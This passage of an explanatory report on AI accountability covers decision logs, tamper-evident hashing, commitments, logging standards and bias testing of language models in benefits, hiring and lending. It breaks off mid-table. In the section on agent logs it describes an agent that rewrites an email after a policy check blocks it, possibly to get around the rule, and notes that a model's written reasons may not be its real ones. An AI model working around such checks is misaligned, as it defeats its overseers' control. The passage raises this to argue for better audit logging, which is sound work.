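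A partial chain of records can be worse than an obvious gap because, as Cobbe and colleagues warn, it may lead people to place the fault in the wrong part of the process. If the city kept only the reviewer's confirmation, R07 would look responsible for an error that began at the tax office and a threshold that M14 changed.

There are two ways to collect the information. Programmers can build recording into each application, which lets them choose what matters but captures only what they thought to include. Alternatively, the operating system or other underlying platform can record all the data that passes between applications, which misses less but produces a huge number of less useful records. Singh and colleagues expect most chains to need both, along with manual notes on things software can't observe, such as an employee's intentions.

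The W3C PROV standard gives organisations a common format for such records. However, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that a common format doesn't guarantee a common meaning. For example, the supplier might record "approved" when an automatic check passes, while the city does so when a person agrees.

Incentives are probably the harder obstacle. These records help establish who is liable, so each company has a reason to keep its part vague. Singh and colleagues note that the records can also clear a company of blame, but that mostly appeals to companies that expect to be cleared. A deployer has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can still make the records a condition.

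### Language models and agents

If the city used a language model to score claims, the log would need to contain everything the model received: the city's instructions, any system prompts that other companies had added, and the claimant's documents. It would also need the settings, the full reply and the exact model version, not only its label. If the supplier withdraws that version, nobody can replay the decision, so the city could ask in its contract for access to old versions for as long as claimants can appeal.

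Even the same version can give different answers to the same claim, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a general remedy for software that makes random choices. The program derives all of them from one starting number, called a seed, and logs that number. Rerunning the program with the same input and seed then gives the same result. This can work if the city runs the model on its own computers, though small numerical differences between machines may still change a word. A customer who uses a model over the internet often can't control the seed.

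In that case, the saved reply is the only evidence of what the model wrote that day. The investigator can still submit the claim another 20 times to see how often the model flags it, which a log of one reply can't show. If the model flags it 19 times, the original result was typical. If it flags it 11 times, the claimant went a month without money because of a result that the model produces only about half the time.

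Randomness also makes abuse possible. *Accountable Algorithms* points out that a decision-maker can rerun a program until it produces the preferred outcome. An official who wanted to investigate someone could do this with a language model and keep only the run that raised a flag. The log should therefore include every run, and the official shouldn't be able to switch it off.

Agents need more detailed logs. An agent is a language model set up to act by calling tools, which are other programs such as a database search or an email service. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows an agent queried a database, but not what it asked or what came back. Nobody could reconstruct the action from that log. In the city's case, the agent might have looked up a different person with the same name.

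Failed steps matter too. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. Wang and colleagues compare logging methods on ten criteria, including whether the log records what the agent had permission to do and any plans or reasons it wrote down. (A model's written reasons are not always its real ones.) They caution that even a detailed log may not be enough evidence to answer an investigator's question.

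*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for logging between organisations. Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and rejected plans. Deployers should configure it for their own use and protect the logs. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the record coherent across organisations. This division is sensible, but it leaves deployers in control of logs that may expose their own conduct.

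### Making a log tamper-evident

User M14 might later wish the log showed 0.38. *Accountable Algorithms* observes that logs are ordinary files, so someone with access can rewrite them to describe events that never happened. Restricting access helps, but outsiders have to trust whoever still has it.

A better protection uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a standard procedure computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, while changing one digit gives a completely different one, and finding two pieces of data with the same code is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself together with the previous hash:

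hash of entry 4417 = H(entry 4417, hash of entry 4416)

If M14 changes 0.32 to 0.38 in entry 4417, the hashes of that entry and every later one change, so anyone who recomputes them will see that they don't match the stored hashes. But if M14 controls the whole log, he or she can replace the stored hashes too. The city should therefore send the latest hash every night to an outside body, perhaps the national audit office, whose copy M14 can't change.

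Nian and colleagues rank logs' protection against tampering on four levels: none, logs that only allow additions, hash chains, and digitally signed entries that outsiders can verify without relying on the original system. Only two of the existing approaches to agent logging they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Performance overhead doesn't seem to be the reason, since checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in their own tests.

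### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The city may have good reasons to keep its model secret, for instance to stop people from adjusting their claims to avoid a flag. It could still use a cryptographic commitment, which *Accountable Algorithms* compares to a document in a sealed envelope. The city computes a short code from the model and the threshold, publishes the code before any claims arrive, and keeps the model, the threshold and an "opening key" secret. If a court later orders the city to reveal them, anyone can check that they match the published code.

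An ordinary hash wouldn't hide a threshold, because an outsider could hash every value from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which of the 101 results matched. The opening key prevents this by mixing a long random number into the calculation.

The city could then add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. It would publish commitments to the decision rule, the claimant's data and the result. The proof would show that the rule, applied to the data, gives the result, while all three stay secret. If every claimant's proof refers to the same commitment to the rule, claimants can verify that the city applied one rule to them all and chose it before it knew who they were. Such proofs can also show, for example, that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that these methods can be inefficient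 for some applications.

Both techniques protect people against an official secretly changing a rule to target them. But like any tamper-evident storage, a hash or a commitment can't show that a record was true when it was made, or that the city logged every claim. To check for missing entries, an auditor has to compare the log with an independent source. If the payment system handled 10,000 claims and the log contains 9,940, the city needs to explain why 60 are missing.

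A valid proof also doesn't show that the rule was fair. The city could produce one for claim 4417 with the income change counted three times and the threshold at 0.32. *Accountable Algorithms* accepts that checking software against its specification can't establish whether the specification is lawful or good policy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. If caseworkers used to look harder at group B, the rule will still carry their habits forward, even though the city can prove that it applies the same rule to everybody.

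### Logging standards

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are preparing ISO/IEC 24970, which sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Members voted on the first full draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had just reached the final draft stage. As of December 2026 it still appears to be a final draft, and the schedule for its European version gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date.

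A European companion, prEN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment in May. It builds on the international standard and connects it to the EU AI Act. It covers how to choose which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and which events might indicate a substantial change to the system. VDE, a German engineering association, adds that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its data or performance, from changes around it, such as different users.

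The draft has a section on events that help deployers monitor a system. But its table of contents has a heading for the people who review results only in the part on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Following the standard may therefore not give a benefits office the reviewer's half of the override table, so the office should ask its supplier for those fields by name.

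### How long to keep the log

The log that lets a claimant challenge a decision also holds details of their income, household and suspected fraud. These records could leak, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that they might also attract law enforcement agencies or surveillance programmes. The risk is greatest for vulnerable people, who make up a large share of those claiming benefits. Deleting everything after a month would protect their privacy, but it would also destroy evidence needed by people who only learn years later that something went wrong. Singh and colleagues leave open how long records should be kept. The law sets minimum periods for some systems, but these don't determine when the records should be deleted.

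The city can ease the conflict by treating parts of the log differently. It could keep the full entry for claim 4417 until the time for appeals has passed, then delete the personal details and keep the totals needed for the override table. Records of model versions and threshold changes contain little personal data about claimants, so the city could keep them much longer. Group membership is the hardest part to handle because it is often sensitive but is needed to compare groups. Keeping it in a separate file and logging each time someone opens that file reduces the risk but does not remove it.

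Tamper-evidence can get in the way of deletion. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests recording what agents do on a blockchain or another ledger that nobody can alter. If the city put claimants' data on such a ledger, it could never remove them. It should store only commitments there and keep the data elsewhere. When the data are due for deletion, the city can delete them together with the opening key, and the commitment left on the ledger will reveal nothing about the claimant. The city won't be able to replay the decision from the commitment, so before deleting the data it needs to be sure that nobody will want to appeal.

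Reviewers have an interest in privacy too. A log that times their work to the second can be used to supervise them, and reviewers who know that a nine-second review looks bad can leave the claim open for two minutes. As with design records, the city would get more honest entries if it kept the log out of staff appraisals. It could still use the timings to study the process, for instance to see whether reviewers have too many claims to read.

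## Testing a system's outputs

The quality of design records and logs depends on the people who keep them. Output testing relies much less on those people, because the tester works from the system's results.

### Planning a test

The tester begins with a question they can answer from the system's outputs, such as "Does the system flag group B's claims more often than group A's?" or "Would the system have flagged this claim under a different name?" These two questions can have different answers for the same system. "Is the system biased?" is too vague, because people disagree about what counts as bias.

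The tester then chooses between real and constructed cases. Real cases show what happened to actual claimants, but those claimants differ in many ways at once. With constructed cases the tester controls every difference, but the cases may be unlike anything the system normally receives. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on software that screens job applicants, concludes that constructed cases can show that a system is able to respond to signs of identity. Finding out how the system responds in practice also requires monitoring real applications.

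The tester should then choose the comparison, the number of cases and the result that would count as a disparity, and write these down, with a date, before seeing any results. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how people can abuse the freedom to decide afterwards. A developer can try different fairness measures, or keep redrawing the groups, until the system looks fair. Critics can do the same until it looks unfair. Someone who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the system treats everybody alike.

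The test should use the same model version, settings and instructions as real claims. If the system contains a language model, the tester should resubmit some unchanged claims to measure how much the model's outputs vary at random. The report should give the size of any difference, its margin of error and whether it met the criterion.

### Three designs

The simplest design compares the rates for different groups in real decisions. The city's flag rates for the two groups were 10 and 15 per cent, a difference of 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, runs from 3.7 to 6.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

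Group rates don't reveal why the gap exists. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss a well-known case from the 1970s, when the graduate school at Berkeley accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. Within individual departments the gap vanished, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people. The city's figures could hide something similar:

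| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 225 of 4,500 flagged (5%) | 100 of 2,000 flagged (5%) |
| Irregular income | 375 of 1,500 flagged (25%) | 500 of 2,000 flagged (25%) |
| All claims | 600 of 6,000 flagged (10%) | 600 of 4,000 flagged (15%) |

An official could say that the system treats the groups alike once you compare similar claims. A claimant could agree with the official on every number in the table but answer that group B has more irregular work, and that the city chose to treat irregular work as suspicious.

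A paired test checks only whether the system responds to one particular feature. Suppose the city switches to a language model, and a tester submits 1,000 claims in two versions that differ only in the claimant's name. In 940 pairs, both versions get the same result. In 45 pairs, the model flags only the version with a name typical of group B, and in 15 it flags only the other version. The gap in flag rates is 30 claims in 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

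The 940 matching pairs don't show which group the model favours, so the usual method, McNemar's test, uses only the other 60. If each of those pairs were equally likely to favour either group, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would be below one in a thousand.

The same test on the city's existing model 1.2 would find no difference, because that model doesn't read names, but the gap between 10 and 15 per cent would remain. A system can therefore pass every paired test on names and still flag one group far more often than another.

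The remaining design varies one input across its range to find thresholds and weights. Suppose a tester who sees only the flags, not the scores, invents a claim from a household of four with late paperwork and tries different numbers of income changes. The system flags the claim from three changes upwards. With punctual paperwork, it does so only from five. The tester repeats this for a household of three and gets three and six. If the model simply adds up its inputs, these results together are possible only if late paperwork counts for more than two income changes and less than three. (The true figure is 0.10 ÷ 0.04, or 2.5.)

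People can now ask the city whether a late form deserves that much suspicion. The tester might also catch the change that user M14 made. Under the approved threshold of 0.38, the household of four with late paperwork would have needed four income changes to be flagged, so anyone who ran the test in April and again in late May would notice the difference.

The design also works on inputs that aren't numbers. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 language models to divide $10,000 among people appealing for help with rent, medical bills or education, and varied the stated cause of their need. On average, people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than people who had brought it on themselves, for instance by quitting a job. Those people in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Adding that the person had started treatment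 raised the amount by $795. A deployer that used these models to allocate aid would be applying a dollar value for this sign of remorse, which few deployers would think to write down.

### How the choice of measure decides the result

An impact ratio is the rate at which one group receives a result divided by the rate for a comparison group. Its best-known use is the four-fifths rule for American employers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools also use impact ratios.

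Employers select people for something they want. Work on algorithms has kept that convention, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines its ratio on the favourable outcome. For a benefit claimant, the favourable outcome is to escape a flag. The city left 90 per cent of group A's claims and 85 per cent of group B's alone:

0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 0.94

This passes the four-fifths rule easily. But the ratio of the flag rates is 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5, so group B's claims were 1.5 times as likely to be flagged. Both figures are correct and come from the same 10,000 claims.

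When the bad outcome is rare, the favourable-outcome ratio changes little even if one group receives that outcome much more often than another. If the city flagged 10 per cent of group A's claims, it could flag up to 28 per cent of group B's and still pass. If it flagged only 1 per cent of group A's, it could flag group B's claims 20 times as often and pass. Real mortgage figures show the same effect. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 American lenders denied 16.6 per cent of Black applicants for the most common type of home loan and 5.8 per cent of non-Hispanic white applicants. Lenders denied Black applicants nearly three times as often, but the ratio of those not denied is 0.89, which passes the test.

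The tester's choice of measure is therefore a value judgement too. Reporting 0.94 gives most weight to the large majority whom the city leaves alone, while reporting 1.5 gives most weight to the people it investigates. For a fraud screen, the second seems to better measure what worries claimants, since the investigation itself is the harm. The tester should still publish the 5-point gap beside it, because flag rates of 0.2 and 0.3 per cent would also give a ratio of 1.5.

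Even in American employment law, the 80 per cent line has always been only part of the test. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the full paragraph containing the rule, under which smaller differences may count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Agencies may also look at evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

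Small samples are a common problem because the ratio takes no account of chance. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, the ratio in one of 34 comparisons fell below 0.80. In that comparison, a model selected 50.0 per cent of candidates with names typical of white men and 64.6 per cent of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The test used only 24 invented profiles, and the paper warns against treating the figure as a finding about any deployed system. In very large samples, even small differences can be statistically significant, as flag rates of 10.0 and 10.3 per cent would be with 100,000 claims in each group.

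### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an outside tester can't get all 10,000 claims and has to ask for a sample. The number needed depends on the smallest gap worth finding. To detect a difference between 10 and 15 per cent, the standard approximation for each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With only 200 claims per group, the tester would miss the gap about two times in three, and the city might then announce that an independent test had found no significant difference.

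Detecting a smaller gap takes far more cases. A gap between 10 and 12.5 per cent takes about 2,500 claims per group to detect, nearly four times as many as a gap twice that size. Some groups in a city won't have that many members, so the tester may have to combine several years of claims or accept that the test would only detect a large disparity.

Testers need a different calculation when they look for a failure that should never happen, such as a flag on a claim with no income changes and perfect paperwork. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because a system that fails once in 100 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 such claimants.

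Testers can easily overlook whether their test cases are independent. Three hundred versions of the same ten claims with different names are closer to ten independent tests than to 300.

### Paired tests of language models

Language models read the whole file, including the name, so paired tests suit them well. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one of the largest. For each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements, they created four pairs of candidates, with the two in each pair differing only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. They then asked fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026 to answer yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

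The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, even after a correction for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B.

The same Llama model showed the opposite tendency on mortgages. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied in 2023 and submitted each one twice, once with its actual neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, the model denied 54.7 per cent of the original applications and 34.0 per cent of the altered ones. Three of the four models tested denied the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly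 more often. The swap did not isolate minority share, because it also changed the area's relative income, although the two areas' incomes had to be close. All four were small models that anyone can download, and lenders may well use others.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. A test that counted only denials would have missed this difference, which matters because an applicant given more reasons has more to fix before applying again.

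*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested salary estimates instead of decisions. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés for six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five models' average salary estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions.

### When the test becomes more realistic

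Simple tests can miss bias that appears under more realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first repeated earlier hiring tests with instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no gap in interview rates. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11.

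The effect was hard to predict. With the culture description from Meta's careers page, three leading commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, then came back when they were told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but removing it made little difference. The written reasoning did not help to detect the problem either. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's apparent race or sex reversed one model's decision, the reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

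Lukk found a similar contrast between obvious and disguised tests. When several appeals for money were identical except for the names, most models split the money equally. When the appeals also described different situations, so that no single prompt looked like a test, the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. That gap was still small compared with the effect of people's reasons for needing help.

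A later study is more reassuring about current models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose their main test in advance and used disguised comparisons. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction.

A result like that is informative only if the method could have detected a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by adding disparities of known size to their data, and they recovered the larger ones well. They also calculated the largest gap consistent with their results. For hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk had found, but for lending and triage rankings they couldn't. The city could run a similar test with little extra work by adding flags to a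 copy of group B's results and checking that its analysis detects them.

### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different models. Gao and colleagues found that the direction reversed between 2023 and 2024, so the city can learn little from a test of GPT-3.5 about a model it might buy today. Even new publications can cover old models. Keita and colleagues reported on GPT-3.5 in November 2026.

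But the same models can produce conflicting results. In Lukk's study, they gave minority claimants slightly higher ratings when rating one charity appeal at a time, but placed Asian claimants slightly lower when ranking several side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it. When they reran Lukk's appeals, both effects went in the original direction but were too uncertain to confirm. The studies' results may differ partly because of the charity appeals themselves, or because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

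How a test signals a user's identity matters at least as much as the question it asks. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts in which people asked for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts conveyed race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. The models' responses to Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the prompts used the same kind of signal, but responses to users of the same race had a correlation of only about 0.66 when the signals differed. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage.

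Some apparent bias has nothing to do with identity. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models which match résumés to jobs could react as strongly to irrelevant edits as to demographic ones. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured. In a side experiment, they initially thought Black names received much lower ratings, but then noticed that those names had been attached to weaker applications. A tester should therefore include a control pair that differs only in a harmless detail, such as a hobby, and shuffle the order of the cases.

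The city should test the system it actually runs, with its own instructions and realistic claims, using more than one signal and format. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions. A published study of the same model can suggest where to look, but it can't replace the city's own test.

### Does changing a name isolate race?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, raises a deeper objection to paired tests, arguing that they rest on a mistaken idea of what race is. Testers treat race as a label they can change while keeping everything else about a person the same. If race is instead a social position, built up through a history of segregation and unequal opportunity, it shapes what everything else in the file means, so changing the label does not produce an "otherwise identical" person to compare.

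It is hard to change only the apparent race of a candidate whose résumé lists Howard University, a historically Black university. If a tester changes the name from Jamal to Greg and keeps the university, Greg's degree may suggest something different from Jamal's, but if the tester also changes the university, the candidates no longer have the same education. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. In the Berkeley case, an analyst who compares men and women within each department assumes that the choice of department is separate from sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that the different paths open to men and women are part of what makes sex a social category.

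One reply is that the tester does not need to change anyone's race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that a name swap changes a signal of race, which is enough to find out whether an employer who detects a candidate's race treats the candidate worse. He accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race takes social knowledge and moral judgement. He limits his claim to discrimination that depends on detecting race, leaving aside harder cases such as proxies. Some testers are now equally careful in their wording. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses racial labels for its résumés only as shorthand for what the names signal.

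Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to keep race itself as a cause. They compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red, and nobody can change its redness without changing its shade. In the same way, race could affect a decision through the lower-level features that make up race, such as names, schools and neighbourhoods. The tester has to state which features those are, so other people can see the list and dispute it.

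Critics and designers of discrimination tests share some ground. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say explicitly that empirical tests of discrimination are possible. They object that researchers decide what to hold fixed according to an unstated view of fair treatment, then present the result as neutral science. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) tries to incorporate this criticism into a test. When it changes a person's race or sex, it also adjusts the features that depend on race or sex before making the comparison.

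In practice, the objection casts more doubt on a test that finds no difference than on one that finds a difference. If the city's system flags a claim under one name and clears it under another, the city has to explain why, whatever race is. If changing the name has no effect, the system may still penalise the short contracts and shared flats that are more common in group B.

Keita and colleagues show how a tester can deal with this. Their male and female résumés differed in names, titles and pronouns, and in descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. On 300 résumés, they varied the descriptive words separately from the names, titles and pronouns. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. Readers may disagree about whether to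 treat those words as part of a candidate's sex or qualifications, and reporting both parts lets them apply their own answer. The city could likewise test the name alone, then the name together with the work and housing patterns that go with it, and state in its test plan why it held the other features fixed.

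## Tracing a disparity to a design choice

Output testing can show that the city flags 10 per cent of group A's claims and 15 per cent of group B's, but not which of the city's choices caused the gap. Someone with the system's components can find out by changing one choice, rebuilding the model and measuring the gap again.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) made the legal case for this method in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They argue that it is hard to prove a person discriminated, because a manager who prefers men may lie about it or not realise it. Experts can rerun a model's decision with a different goal, which nobody can do with the manager's.

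### The trainer and the screener

The word "algorithm" often covers two programs. The screener takes the facts about one person and returns a prediction, as model 1.2 does when it scores a claim. The trainer builds the screener from past cases. A large screener may be unreadable, but the trainer produces it mechanically from what people supply. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore look for discrimination in three human choices: the target outcome, the candidate inputs and the training procedure, in which they include the selection of past cases.

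The main example is a hypothetical estate agency accused of favouring men in hiring. When the firm hires without an algorithm, a rejected applicant points out that she has more education than the men who got jobs. The firm replies that experience mattered more. She calls this an excuse, and the managers' testimony doesn't settle the dispute.

If the firm had used an algorithm, her lawyers could demand the trainer, the screener and the data. Suppose their experts find that the screener treats equally qualified men and women alike, but that the firm set the trainer to predict first-year sales, and this target leads the firm to hire fewer women. When the experts retrain the model to predict sales over two years, the disparity disappears and the firm's total sales hardly change. The firm would then struggle to defend its target. The example is simple because the fairer target hardly affects sales,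 but if it did reduce them, retraining would also show by how much.

All this requires stored, fixed versions of the trainer, the screener and the training data, which many organisations don't have. Search engines and online advertisers, for example, retrain their models constantly and may keep no snapshot. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require storage, though they accept that this could be expensive. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

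*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal argument for full disclosure. In its model, the regulator doesn't know which firms are prejudiced or which facts about applicants predict good work. Allowing firms to use more facts improves their predictions but also gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen people out. If every firm must disclose its data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator learns which facts are predictive and can hold all similar firms to the same rule, which eliminates discrimination in the model. This result assumes that applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average regardless of group, which a real regulator could not take for granted.

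A city that rents a language model can't meet the conditions because it has neither the training data nor the means to retrain the model. It can still rewrite its instructions or rubric and rerun stored claims. That would trace only the part of a gap that comes from the city's choices, not the developer's.

### Retraining the city's model

The city's investigators should begin by retraining the model with nothing changed. If the stored components don't reproduce the 5-point gap, either a component is missing or somebody altered the model after training. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two further checks for tampering. An outside expert can train a model from the same ingredients and see whether it predicts much better than the official one, which would suggest that the developer built the official model badly, perhaps on purpose. The expert can also run the training code on invented data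 in which group B makes fewer errors than group A. If the resulting model still flags group B more often, the code may contain a hidden instruction.

Next, the investigators change one choice at a time. Entry 2 of the design record lists a rejected target, an overpayment above €1,000, so they try that. They also suspect that the past cases contribute to the disparity, because caseworkers chose which claims to review. If the city once reviewed a random sample of claims for its accounts, the investigators can train on those instead.

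They adjust the threshold each time so that the model flags exactly 1,200 claims. Otherwise a stricter threshold could shrink the gap by flagging fewer claims, and they would wrongly attribute the change to the new target or sample.

| Target outcome | Past cases | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any correction | Chosen by caseworkers | 600 (10%) | 600 (15%) | 5 points |
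| Overpayment above €1,000 | Chosen by caseworkers | 680 (11.33%) | 520 (13%) | 1.67 points |
| Any correction | Random sample | 648 (10.8%) | 552 (13.8%) | 3 points |
| Overpayment above €1,000 | Random sample | 696 (11.6%) | 504 (12.6%) | 1 point |

The two choices together account for 4 of the 5 points. The table doesn't show what the city would give up by changing them. With the new target, for instance, the model would stop looking for claimants whom the city had underpaid. Entry 2 lists those claimants' interests as a reason for the original choice.

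### Why the order of the changes matters

The order in which investigators change the target and the past cases affects how many of the 4 points they attribute to each.

| Order | Credited to the target | Credited to the past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Target, then past cases | 5 − 1.67 = 3.33 | 1.67 − 1 = 0.67 |
| Past cases, then target | 3 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 2.67 | 1.33 |

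With correct arithmetic, a critic of the target could report that it caused five times as much of the gap as the past cases did, while the official who chose the target could report that the two contributed equally.

The shares vary because the two choices overlap. Caseworkers who check group B more closely will find more small mistakes there, and a target that counts every correction turns those mistakes into a higher score. Caseworkers tend to find the large overpayments in both groups, whichever group they focus on, so once the city stops counting small corrections, it matters less whose claims they reviewed.

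Averaging over every possible order gives each choice a single share, which game theorists call its Shapley value. This method treats the choices evenly, but it is a convention for dividing the overlap and does not show which choice was responsible. The number of models to train also doubles with each added two-option choice, so six such choices would require 64. A report should give the gap for each combination as well as the averaged shares, so readers can see how large the overlap is.

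Kleinberg and colleagues also offer a formula for splitting a disparity. Let D stand for the difference between two groups' averages. Let f be what the deployer really cares about, g the target it chose, h the prediction of g that the chosen inputs would allow with ideal training, and t the prediction that the trainer actually learned:

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

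The brackets stand for the target, the inputs and the training, and D(f) is the difference that exists in the world. The equation always holds, because everything on the right except D(t) cancels out. But it takes the choices in one order, starting with the target, and another order could give each choice a different share. Nobody can observe f directly. The formula also covers only average scores, so it leaves out what the city's reviewers did after scoring, when they widened the gap from 5 points in flags to 6.5 in investigations.

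### Health costs and health needs

The hospital algorithm that used healthcare costs as its target is the best-known real case. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large American hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically became candidates for an extra-care programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

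The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, keeping the inputs and procedure the same and changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target must therefore explain the difference.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent. This was an experiment, so it doesn't show how many hospitals adopted a better target.

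### Tax audits in the United States

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from name and neighbourhood. Using these probabilities, they calculated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

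Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Some claimants underpay tax by claiming a child who doesn't qualify, which inflates the credit, while others hide business income. The main IRS programme for these returns looked for overclaimed credits.

To find out whether this objective mattered, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found on returns the IRS had not audited. They used audits of nearly 72,000 randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014 and kept those who had claimed the credit. They trained one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax. They also simulated perfect versions of both, which ranked returns by what the audits had found. Each version selected the same share of claimants as the IRS had, about 1.45 per cent.

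| How the returns were selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
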